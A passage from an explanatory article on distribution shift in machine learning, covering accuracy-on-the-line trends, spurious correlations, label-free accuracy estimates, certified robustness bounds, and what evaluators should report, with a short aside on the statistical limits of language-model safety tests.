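Three of the datasets had a spurious correlation. For example, if most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, the minority consists of outdoor cats and indoor dogs. In the other three, the minority was rare but not tied to a spurious correlation. Plots of majority against minority accuracy formed a curve, which Liang and colleagues call a moon shape. On the probit scale, the curve became a straight line for the datasets without a spurious correlation but stayed curved for those with one.

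Invented figures show how such a curve can change the ranking:

| Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 85% | 65% |
| 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 62.5% |
| 98% | 60% | 94.2% | 79% |

The second model relies more on the background than the first, so it does better on the majority and worse on the minority. The third model has learned enough about the animals to do better on both.

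To test the cause, Liang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images of birds, cars, horses and planes. The task was to separate things that fly from things that stay on land. They varied how strongly being a vehicle or an animal predicted the answer, while keeping the number of images, the size of each class and the numbers of vehicles and animals fixed. Stronger correlations produced more sharply curved plots. The curve also appeared in networks trained from scratch and with several methods designed for distribution shifts.

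The models on these curves stay close to a single curve instead of scattering as they do under a targeted shift. ID accuracy can still predict OOD accuracy if the curve's shape is known, but a straight-line fit will often overestimate it. Splitting the test set by the suspected feature and plotting the two accuracies makes the pattern easier to see.

This check needs labels, but a method by Baek and colleagues estimates OOD accuracy without them, from how often pairs of models agree. Liang and colleagues found that the method overestimates accuracy when there is a spurious correlation, because models that rely on the same misleading feature agree even when they are wrong.

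### Models that have learned about the shift

The departures so far have mostly lowered OOD accuracy, but a model can also rise above the line if its pretraining data contained information about D′. In the simulation with 100,000 dimensions, a cosine of only 0.03 with Δ raises the OOD accuracy of a model with 90% ID accuracy by 0.47 probits, from 81.5% to 91%.

Extra data do not always have this effect. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on each task. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy both rose, and the models stayed on the original line. On iWildCam-WILDS, where models identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras at new locations, the pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. They also fit their line more tightly, with an R² of 0.881 against 0.536 for the networks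 trained from scratch.

Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the networks learned from ImageNet to cope with different viewpoints, which helps with a new camera position but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above. The strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also affected the iWildCam trend, so pretraining is not the only influence. To check whether the extra data moved a model off the line, one can train the same architecture on the same task data without the pretraining.

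Information can leak more directly through the choice of model. Suppose ten models with 95% ID accuracy on Camelyon17 have OOD accuracies drawn uniformly at random between 50% and 95%. Their average would be about 73%, but someone who tested all ten on the new hospital and reported only the best would typically report about 91%. Researchers in domain generalisation train models on data from several sources, called domains, and aim for them to work on an unseen one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method in this field is incomplete without a rule for selecting the final model.

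Even a careful selection rule does not remove what a model learned before the experiment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but does not address pretrained weights. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) considers it unclear whether newer methods are better or only start from stronger pretrained networks. A test set collected after the developers have finished the model removes any advantage from selection or memorised test images, but not any advantage from general familiarity with that kind of image.

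### Do benchmarks with a line lack harmful shifts?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets for testing methods of domain generalisation. They found that ordinary training, when carefully implemented, did as well as the best specialised methods. This is surprising if models rely on spurious features and doing so lowers their accuracy on these tests.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many domain generalization benchmarks do not penalise models for relying on spurious features. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test this reliance but lacks such a shift. According to a related workshop paper,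 *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one condition is that the relation between the non-causal feature and the label reverses in the shifted distribution D′, or that the feature's signal becomes sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

The earlier background example illustrates both cases. When the background predicts the correct label for only 10% of the images in D′, its relation to the label has reversed. At 70%, it still predicts the correct label more often than not, but models that use it do worse than models that identify the object with 80% accuracy. At 85%, using the background still helps, and the points lie on a rising line even though the background has become less reliable.

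Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most show the linear trend. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, the audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and the researchers also found spurious correlations in CivilComments, a collection of online comments. They recommend choosing benchmarks that don't show the trend and not averaging results across datasets, since an average can hide the few that reveal a problem. For future tests, they suggest looking for events that change the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

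Some independent evidence supports the claim that benchmarks cover too few kinds of shift. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that the researchers who built NICO++, a dataset of 200,000 images, measured earlier datasets and found that they covered only a narrow range of shifts.

An overall linear trend does not prove that a dataset contains no harmful shift. Salaudeen and colleagues used OODSelect to find large subsets with the opposite trend inside datasets that show the line overall. They say the common interpretation is that benchmarks show the line because harmful shifts are rare in practice, and Teney and colleagues concede that a complete swap of backgrounds between classes may be rare. If a hospital or company will face only mild shifts, a benchmark with mild shifts is a suitable test, and higher ID accuracy is a sensible goal.

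Stanford HAI describes a real case in which a model was trained to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can miss untreated patients, who don't have one yet and most need a diagnosis.

The recommendation to prefer benchmarks without the linear trend has a weakness. Harmful spurious features remove the trend, but so do white noise and perhaps a test set of near-identical images, so its absence does not show that a benchmark tests for spurious features. Keeping only the datasets on which current models depart from the trend also selects tests by the models' behaviour, much as adversarial filtering selects examples. It would be safer to identify the spurious feature first and check that its relation to the label changes.

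The audit examined popular benchmarks, and Teney and colleagues chose datasets already used in research on OOD accuracy, some of which were built to contain a misleading feature. Neither selection is a representative sample of the shifts that occur when models are deployed, so neither can establish how common harmful shifts are.

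## What a benchmark result can certify

A test score can support a guarantee if the guarantee is limited to specified data, even though nobody can list in advance every shift a model will encounter. The safest guarantee covers only fresh data from the same distribution as the test set.

### Fresh data from the same distribution

Suppose a model gets 9,000 of 10,000 test examples right. If the examples are independent draws from D, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

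√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003,

or 0.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the ID accuracy is 90% to within about 0.6 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated tests. With 1,000 examples the margin is 1.9 points, and with 100 it is 5.9.

Comparing two models on the same examples can be more precise than measuring either model's accuracy, because the examples that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose two models have accuracies of 90% and 91% on 10,000 examples. If their errors are independent, exactly one model is right on 17% of the examples, and the margin of error on the one-point difference is 0.8 points. If the weaker model also misses every example the stronger one misses, exactly one is right on 1% of the examples, and the margin is 0.2 points. The similarity that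 Mania and Sra found between real models therefore makes ID rankings more reliable than one would judge from each model's separate margin of error.

These margins assume that nobody used the test set to choose the model. If a developer tries 100 models that all have a true accuracy of 90% and independent errors, the best of them will score about 90.75% on average, and the usual interval around that score will miss the truth. The union bound from Theorem 1 gives a wider margin that allows for such a choice. Together with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, it gives

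margin = √(log(2N/δ) / 2n)

for all N models at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 points for one model and 2.3 points for a thousand. The developer must have fixed the list of models without looking at the test set.

The examples must also be independent, and patches of tissue from a single slide are not. Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only new samples from exactly the same distribution, which is why Miller and colleagues call it narrow.

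### One known shift and one family of models

A fitted line supports a prediction about a different distribution. Miller and colleagues define what has to be true for the prediction to work. Two distributions D and D′ and a family of models have the correlation property, to within a tolerance τ, if

|L(acc_D(f)) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ τ for every model f in the family,

where L is a fixed increasing function. For a line on the probit scale, L(a) = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(a) + offset). Their conjecture about the re-collected datasets is that τ is one percentage point for models trained on D alone by empirical risk minimisation.

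A linear trend is a property of one pair of distributions, so a line fitted to one shift may not predict accuracy correctly under another. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are both careful re-collections of CIFAR-10, but their lines differ. A model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should get about 88% on the first and 84% on the second. Miller and colleagues observe that linear trends often hold across a range of related shifts, so it is reasonable to expect a trend found under one shift to appear under similar ones. This is a reason to choose models by ID accuracy when future shifts are of a familiar kind, but it does not guarantee that the trend will hold.

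Whether a shift gives a tight line also depends on the family of models. In the Gaussian model, no Δ can give a tight line for all linear classifiers, because some classifier's weights always point directly against Δ. Theorem 1 covers only classifiers that are independent of Δ, so it doesn't apply when someone chooses Δ to target a particular model.

Fitting the line normally takes labelled data from D′. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate it without labels. They replace accuracy with agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. When the accuracies of many neural networks lie close to a line, the agreements between pairs of them also lie close to a line, with nearly the same slope and offset. The simplest version of their method has four steps:

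1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled examples from D.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on examples from D and on unlabelled examples from D′.
3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line.
4. Apply that line to each model's ID accuracy.

The next table gives the OOD accuracy of a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, calculated from the slopes and offsets that Baek and colleagues report. The last column gives their method's average error over all the networks they tested.

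| Shifted test set | OOD accuracy from the accuracy line | OOD accuracy from the agreement line | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 87.9% | 88.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 83.6% | 87.6% | 3.9 |
| Artificial fog | 87.4% | 88.3% | 1.8 |
| Artificial snow | 83.3% | 84.0% | 2.0 |

A refined version also uses each model's own agreements on D′. For two models, it assumes that

average OOD accuracy = OOD agreement + slope × (average ID accuracy − ID agreement),

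with every quantity in probits. Each pair of models supplies one such equation, and with at least three models the equations determine every OOD accuracy. This version has an average error of 1.3 points on the satellite images and 2.1 on ImageNet-V2, but about 5 points on Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs.

Agreement is also scattered on those last two datasets. On Camelyon17, R² is 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, so a user can see without any labels that the estimate deserves little trust. The method does not need a large collection of models. Baek and colleagues got an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 using snapshots of a single network during training. They do not claim the pattern is universal, and they found that the two lines do not match for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests.

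A chosen shift can make both the estimate and the check fail, because agreement depends only on the models' answers, not on whether they are right. Suppose that on a two-class task, all the models in a pool get the same 86% of examples right and the same 4% wrong, and disagree on the other 10%. A model that gets half of the disputed examples right has 91% accuracy. Someone who knows the labels and the models' answers can build a test set with the same share of disputed examples, but in which all the models are right on 45% of examples and wrong on 45%. Every pair of models agrees as often as before, so the agreements lie on the diagonal and the method still predicts 91%, but the model's accuracy is 50%. Liang and colleagues found that spurious features can produce a milder form of this error without anyone's intervention.

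A shift aimed at a single model is easier to detect than one that exploits a weakness the models share. In the earlier simulation, the shift with c = −0.03 would lower the target's agreement with an equally accurate, unrelated classifier from 70% to 60%, while two unrelated classifiers would agree with each other as often as before. An evaluator with several models could see this without labels.

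### Every shift within a given distance

A bound that holds for all the shifts in a set does not depend on how anyone chose among them. The older inequality that limits the gap between ID and OOD accuracy is a bound of this kind. One choice for its distance d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any set of labelled examples:

d(D, D′) = the maximum over all sets A of |D(A) − D′(A)|.

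The examples that f labels correctly form one such set. Its probability is acc_D(f) under D and acc_D′(f) under D′, so

acc_D′(f) ≥ acc_D(f) − d(D, D′).

A model with 95% ID accuracy therefore keeps at least 85% accuracy under any shift with a distance of 0.1. Someone who knows the model can lower its accuracy to exactly 85% by moving 0.1 of the total probability from examples it gets right to examples it gets wrong.

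This worst case is the same for every model with 95% ID accuracy. If each model faced its own worst shift, the points would lie on a line parallel to the diagonal when accuracy is plotted on untransformed axes. Under attacks on individual images, however, two models that were equally accurate on clean images had robust accuracies of 66% and 0%. Those attacks could change each pixel only slightly, so the result depended on how close each model's errors were to ordinary images. Total variation doesn't depend on closeness, so probability can move to any image the model misclassifies, however different it looks from the original data.

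The common worst-case line does not predict the models' accuracies when they all face the same shift. Suppose two models have ID accuracies of 95% and 90%, and the second gets some examples right that the first gets wrong. A shift with a distance of 0.1 can lower the first model's accuracy to 85% and raise the second's to 95% or more.

For most shifts in image data, the bound guarantees nothing. Almost no foggy image is also an original CIFAR-10 image, so the set of foggy images has a probability of almost 1 under D′ and almost 0 under D. The distance is therefore about 1 and the guaranteed accuracy about 0%, although networks with 95% ID accuracy still classify about 87% of foggy images correctly.

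### Every subgroup of a given size

A different set of shifts keeps the examples as they are and changes only how common they are. Suppose D′ is a subgroup that makes up a share s of D, such as the patients of one clinic. The overall error is the sum of each group's share multiplied by its error, so even if all the model's mistakes fall in this group, s times the group's error can't exceed the overall error. Hence

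accuracy on the group ≥ max(0, 1 − error/s).

With 5% error overall, a group that makes up 20% of the data has at least 75% accuracy. The guarantee weakens quickly for smaller groups:

| Error on D | Share of 50% | Share of 20% | Share of 10% | Share of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 80% |

The same reasoning covers changes in the mix of several groups. If no group's share grows by more than a factor k, the error grows by at most a factor k. In the datasets of Liang and colleagues, the minority's share rises from 10% to 50%, so k is 5. A model with 95% ID accuracy must then have at least 75% OOD accuracy. It would have exactly 75% if it made all its ID mistakes on the minority, and about 97% if it made none of them there.

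Here too, the worst-case accuracy on a group of a given size depends only on ID accuracy, because the worst group contains all of the model's errors and the rest are examples it gets right. Adversarial filtering, which keeps only the examples a weaker reference model gets wrong, can produce such a group for a better model. If those examples include all of the better model's errors, no other selection of the same size would give it lower accuracy.

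Most groups that people care about are not chosen to contain one model's errors. If the errors were spread evenly, a group with a 20% share would have 95% accuracy instead of the worst-case 75%. An evaluator who can identify the group should measure its accuracy directly. Out of 10,000 test examples, 2,000 would belong to the group, enough to measure an accuracy of 90% to within 1.3 points. The bound is useful mainly for groups that nobody has identified, and it magnifies any sampling error. If the measured error is 5% but the true error could be as high as 5.4%, the guaranteed accuracy for a group with a 20% share falls from 75% to 73%.

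### Certificates for changed inputs

A bound on altered inputs needs a distance that takes account of how far each input moves, as well as a model that can't change its answers abruptly. Randomised smoothing provides such a model by adding random noise to each input before classifying it. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and someone moves the input by a length z. The noisy versions of the original and the altered input overlap heavily if z is small. The total variation distance between them is

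ψ(z) = 2Φ(z/2σ) − 1,

so the chance of a correct answer can't fall by more than ψ(z), whatever the network does with the noisy input.

The usual form of the method protects one input at a time. It classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies get the correct label, any change shorter than 0.52 still leaves more than half of them correct, so the answer stays the same.

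Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, extend this to whole distributions. They measure a shift by its Wasserstein distance ε, the smallest average distance that the inputs must move to turn D into D′, with every input keeping its label. Their model classifies just one noisy copy of each input. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. Pair each original input with its shifted version in the way that makes the average distance smallest.
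2. For a pair at distance z, the chance of a correct answer differs by at most ψ(z).
3. Because ψ flattens out as z grows, the average of ψ(z) over all pairs is at most ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

The noisy model's accuracy on D′ is therefore at least its accuracy on D minus ψ(ε). Suppose a model has 80% accuracy on D with noise of σ = 0.5, and 60% with σ = 1. These accuracies are invented, but the losses come from the formula. The distances are for images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

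| Average change per image, ε | Guaranteed accuracy, σ = 0.5 | Guaranteed accuracy, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 40% |
| 1 | 12% | 22% |

More noise lowers the starting accuracy but makes the guarantee decline more slowly. An evaluator who estimates the starting accuracy from 10,000 images should also subtract about 0.8 points for sampling error.

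These figures hold even if the person who chooses D′ knows everything about the network. That person may also move some images further than others, for example by moving half of them by 1 and leaving the rest alone, because ε limits only the average. The method needs no assumption about the network's architecture or training. As in the earlier bounds, once the noise and the distance are fixed, the guaranteed accuracy depends only on accuracy on D, but here that means the noisy model's accuracy.

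The guarantee covers only shifts that are small in the chosen distance, and a newly collected photograph differs from an old one by more than a slight alteration. If two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.2 in each of their 3,072 values, the Euclidean distance between them is about 11, and with σ = 0.5 the guarantee ends at a much smaller distance. Kumar and colleagues also certify changes of colour, hue, brightness and saturation by adding noise to the settings of the transformation instead of the pixels. A strong change of colour may be a small shift in those settings even though it changes the pixels a lot.

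In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the certified accuracy was often higher than an ordinary network's accuracy on randomly transformed images. For small shifts, it was also fairly close to the accuracy of a network trained with the noise. The certificate is therefore informative for these transformations. But the evaluator has to know in advance which transformation will occur, and an image that the transformation can't produce is infinitely far away by this measure.

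### Bounds from unlabelled data

When unlabelled examples from D′ are available, an evaluator can bound the error on that particular shift instead of on a whole set. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from a simple identity. For any rule h that assigns labels to inputs, they define the disagreement discrepancy

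disc(f, h) = share of D′ on which f and h disagree − share of D on which they disagree.

If h is the true labelling rule, disagreement is the same thing as error, so

error on D′ = error on D + disc(f, true labels).

Nobody knows the last term without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the largest discrepancy they can find. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with f on D and disagree with it on D′. The critic is a linear function of the features in the network's last layers, or of its logits, the raw scores that it gives each class. The method assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true one. Under that assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

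error on D′ ≤ measured error on D + measured discrepancy + √((n + 4m) log(1/δ) / 2nm),

where n and m are the numbers of examples from D and D′.

Suppose a model has 5% error on D, and its critic disagrees with it on 2% of D and 22% of D′. With 10,000 examples from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the upper bound on OOD error is 5 + (22 − 2) + 3.4 = 28.4%, so OOD accuracy is at least 71.6%. With only 68 examples from D′, as in the smallest test sets in the study, the last term alone would be 19 points.

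The argument for the assumption is that the true labels are not chosen to make this particular model fail. If every fairly simple rule that fits the labels on D implies a low error on D′, Rosenfeld and Garg consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true rule. Older bounds had to allow for the greatest disagreement between any two models in a class, which usually made them useless in practice. The new bound fixes one of the two models, so it is much tighter.

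Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from the sampling term, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. Confirming it for a new shift therefore requires the missing labels. They tested it on 11 image datasets for which they had labels. The table compares the bound with two estimates based on the networks' confidence. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the predicted error.

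| Method | Average error of the prediction | Coverage | Coverage for domain-adversarial networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 2% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
| Critic using logits | 15.0 points | 99% | 75% |
| Critic using all features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |

The first two columns of figures are for networks trained in other ways. The confidence methods are designed to give an accurate estimate rather than a safe limit, so coverage near 100% is not expected, but they still underestimated the error in most cases. The critics almost never underestimated it for these networks, but their predictions were much further from the true error.

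The last column shows how the assumption can fail. Domain-adversarial training makes a network's features look alike on D and D′. A critic that uses only those features, or logits computed from them, can't easily agree with the network on one distribution and disagree on the other, so its discrepancy is small even when the true error is large. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from their theory. Someone who chooses D′ can exploit the same weakness by altering inputs so that they have the same features as ordinary examples of the wrong class, because no critic that uses those features can then expose the mistake.

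Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a separate problem with the critic's training. The critic is trained on a smooth substitute for disagreement, because counting disagreements gives no gradient. They prove that with more than two classes, even a critic that perfectly optimises Rosenfeld and Garg's substitute can miss the largest discrepancy. With ten classes, the error arises for inputs that are between about 0.56 and 1 times as likely under D as under D′. The critic should disagree with the model on these inputs, but the substitute rewards it for agreeing. A critic that finds too little disagreement gives a bound that looks tighter and may be false.

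Their corrected substitute found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shifts and models. But with both versions, the bound failed more often than it should have when δ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had reported no such excess, but that comparison left out the domain-adversarial networks, which Marchant and colleagues included.

Marchant and colleagues also tested the method on data chosen to defeat it. They altered up to half of the D′ images, within a limit on each pixel, to make the true error exceed the bound by as much as possible. Of the three substitutes they compared, the corrected one found the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases without an attack and in every case when half of the images were altered. This makes it the best of the three, but it doesn't show that its bound holds under attack. They take the experiment to show that the assumptions behind such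 bounds may fail in practice.

### What a failed attack establishes

A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives only an upper bound because its search can miss harmful changes. If a certificate guarantees 42% accuracy and the strongest attack within the same perturbation limit leaves 65% of answers correct, the true robust accuracy can be anything from 42% to 65%.

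Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, and how close the two are depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. Suppose a model has 65% measured robust accuracy under an attack. If the attack finds a harmful change for 90% of the inputs that have one, the true figure is 61%. If it finds one for half of them, the true figure is 30%, and if it finds one for 35%, the true figure is zero. The evaluator usually doesn't know what share the attack finds.

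Kumar and colleagues note that defences built against one attack may fail against another, and that newer attacks have made earlier defences ineffective. The size of the loss varies. One of the CIFAR-10 defences described earlier failed completely under a standard set of attacks, while the attack designed for MeanSparse lowered its score by only about two points. A score from attacks that ignore how a defence works is therefore weak evidence of how the defence will perform against an attacker who takes its design into account.

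The same limits apply to safety tests of language models. Suppose a system gives no harmful answer to 10,000 independent test prompts. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on prompts from the same source is below about 0.03%. At a rate of 0.03%, a million such prompts would still produce about 300 failures. The test puts no limit on the failure rate when someone picks the prompts after studying the system. Such prompts may be so rare in the test distribution that the subgroup bound is zero, or they may not occur in it. An average over fixed prompts measures how often ordinary use goes wrong, and it can't replace a test by people trying to find failures. If they find none, that result is again only an upper limit on how safe the system is.

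### What an evaluator should report

Two identical scores can support very different claims, so a reader needs to know how the test came about. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting both ID and OOD accuracy, with a scatter plot of comparable models, so that readers can see whether a new method rises above the existing trend. When anyone might have selected the test with knowledge of the models, an evaluator should also report:

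- **Who chose the test data, and when.** A test that someone fixed before the model existed can't target it, though the model's developers may have trained on it.
- **What the choosers knew.** They may have had only scores, the answers to each example, the model's weights, or access to similar models.
- **Which models helped to build the test.** This includes any model that filtered examples or screened questions, and any tested model that shares its pretrained base.
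- **How much they tried.** A reader needs the number of candidate datasets, models and attack attempts behind the published result, including the unsuccessful ones.
- **How many independent examples there are.** The margin of error should allow for near-copies and for examples from the same patient, camera or document.
- **Which shifts the claim covers.** A certificate needs its distance and limit, a bound needs its assumption, and a result from an attack needs a statement of whether anyone adapted the attack to the model.
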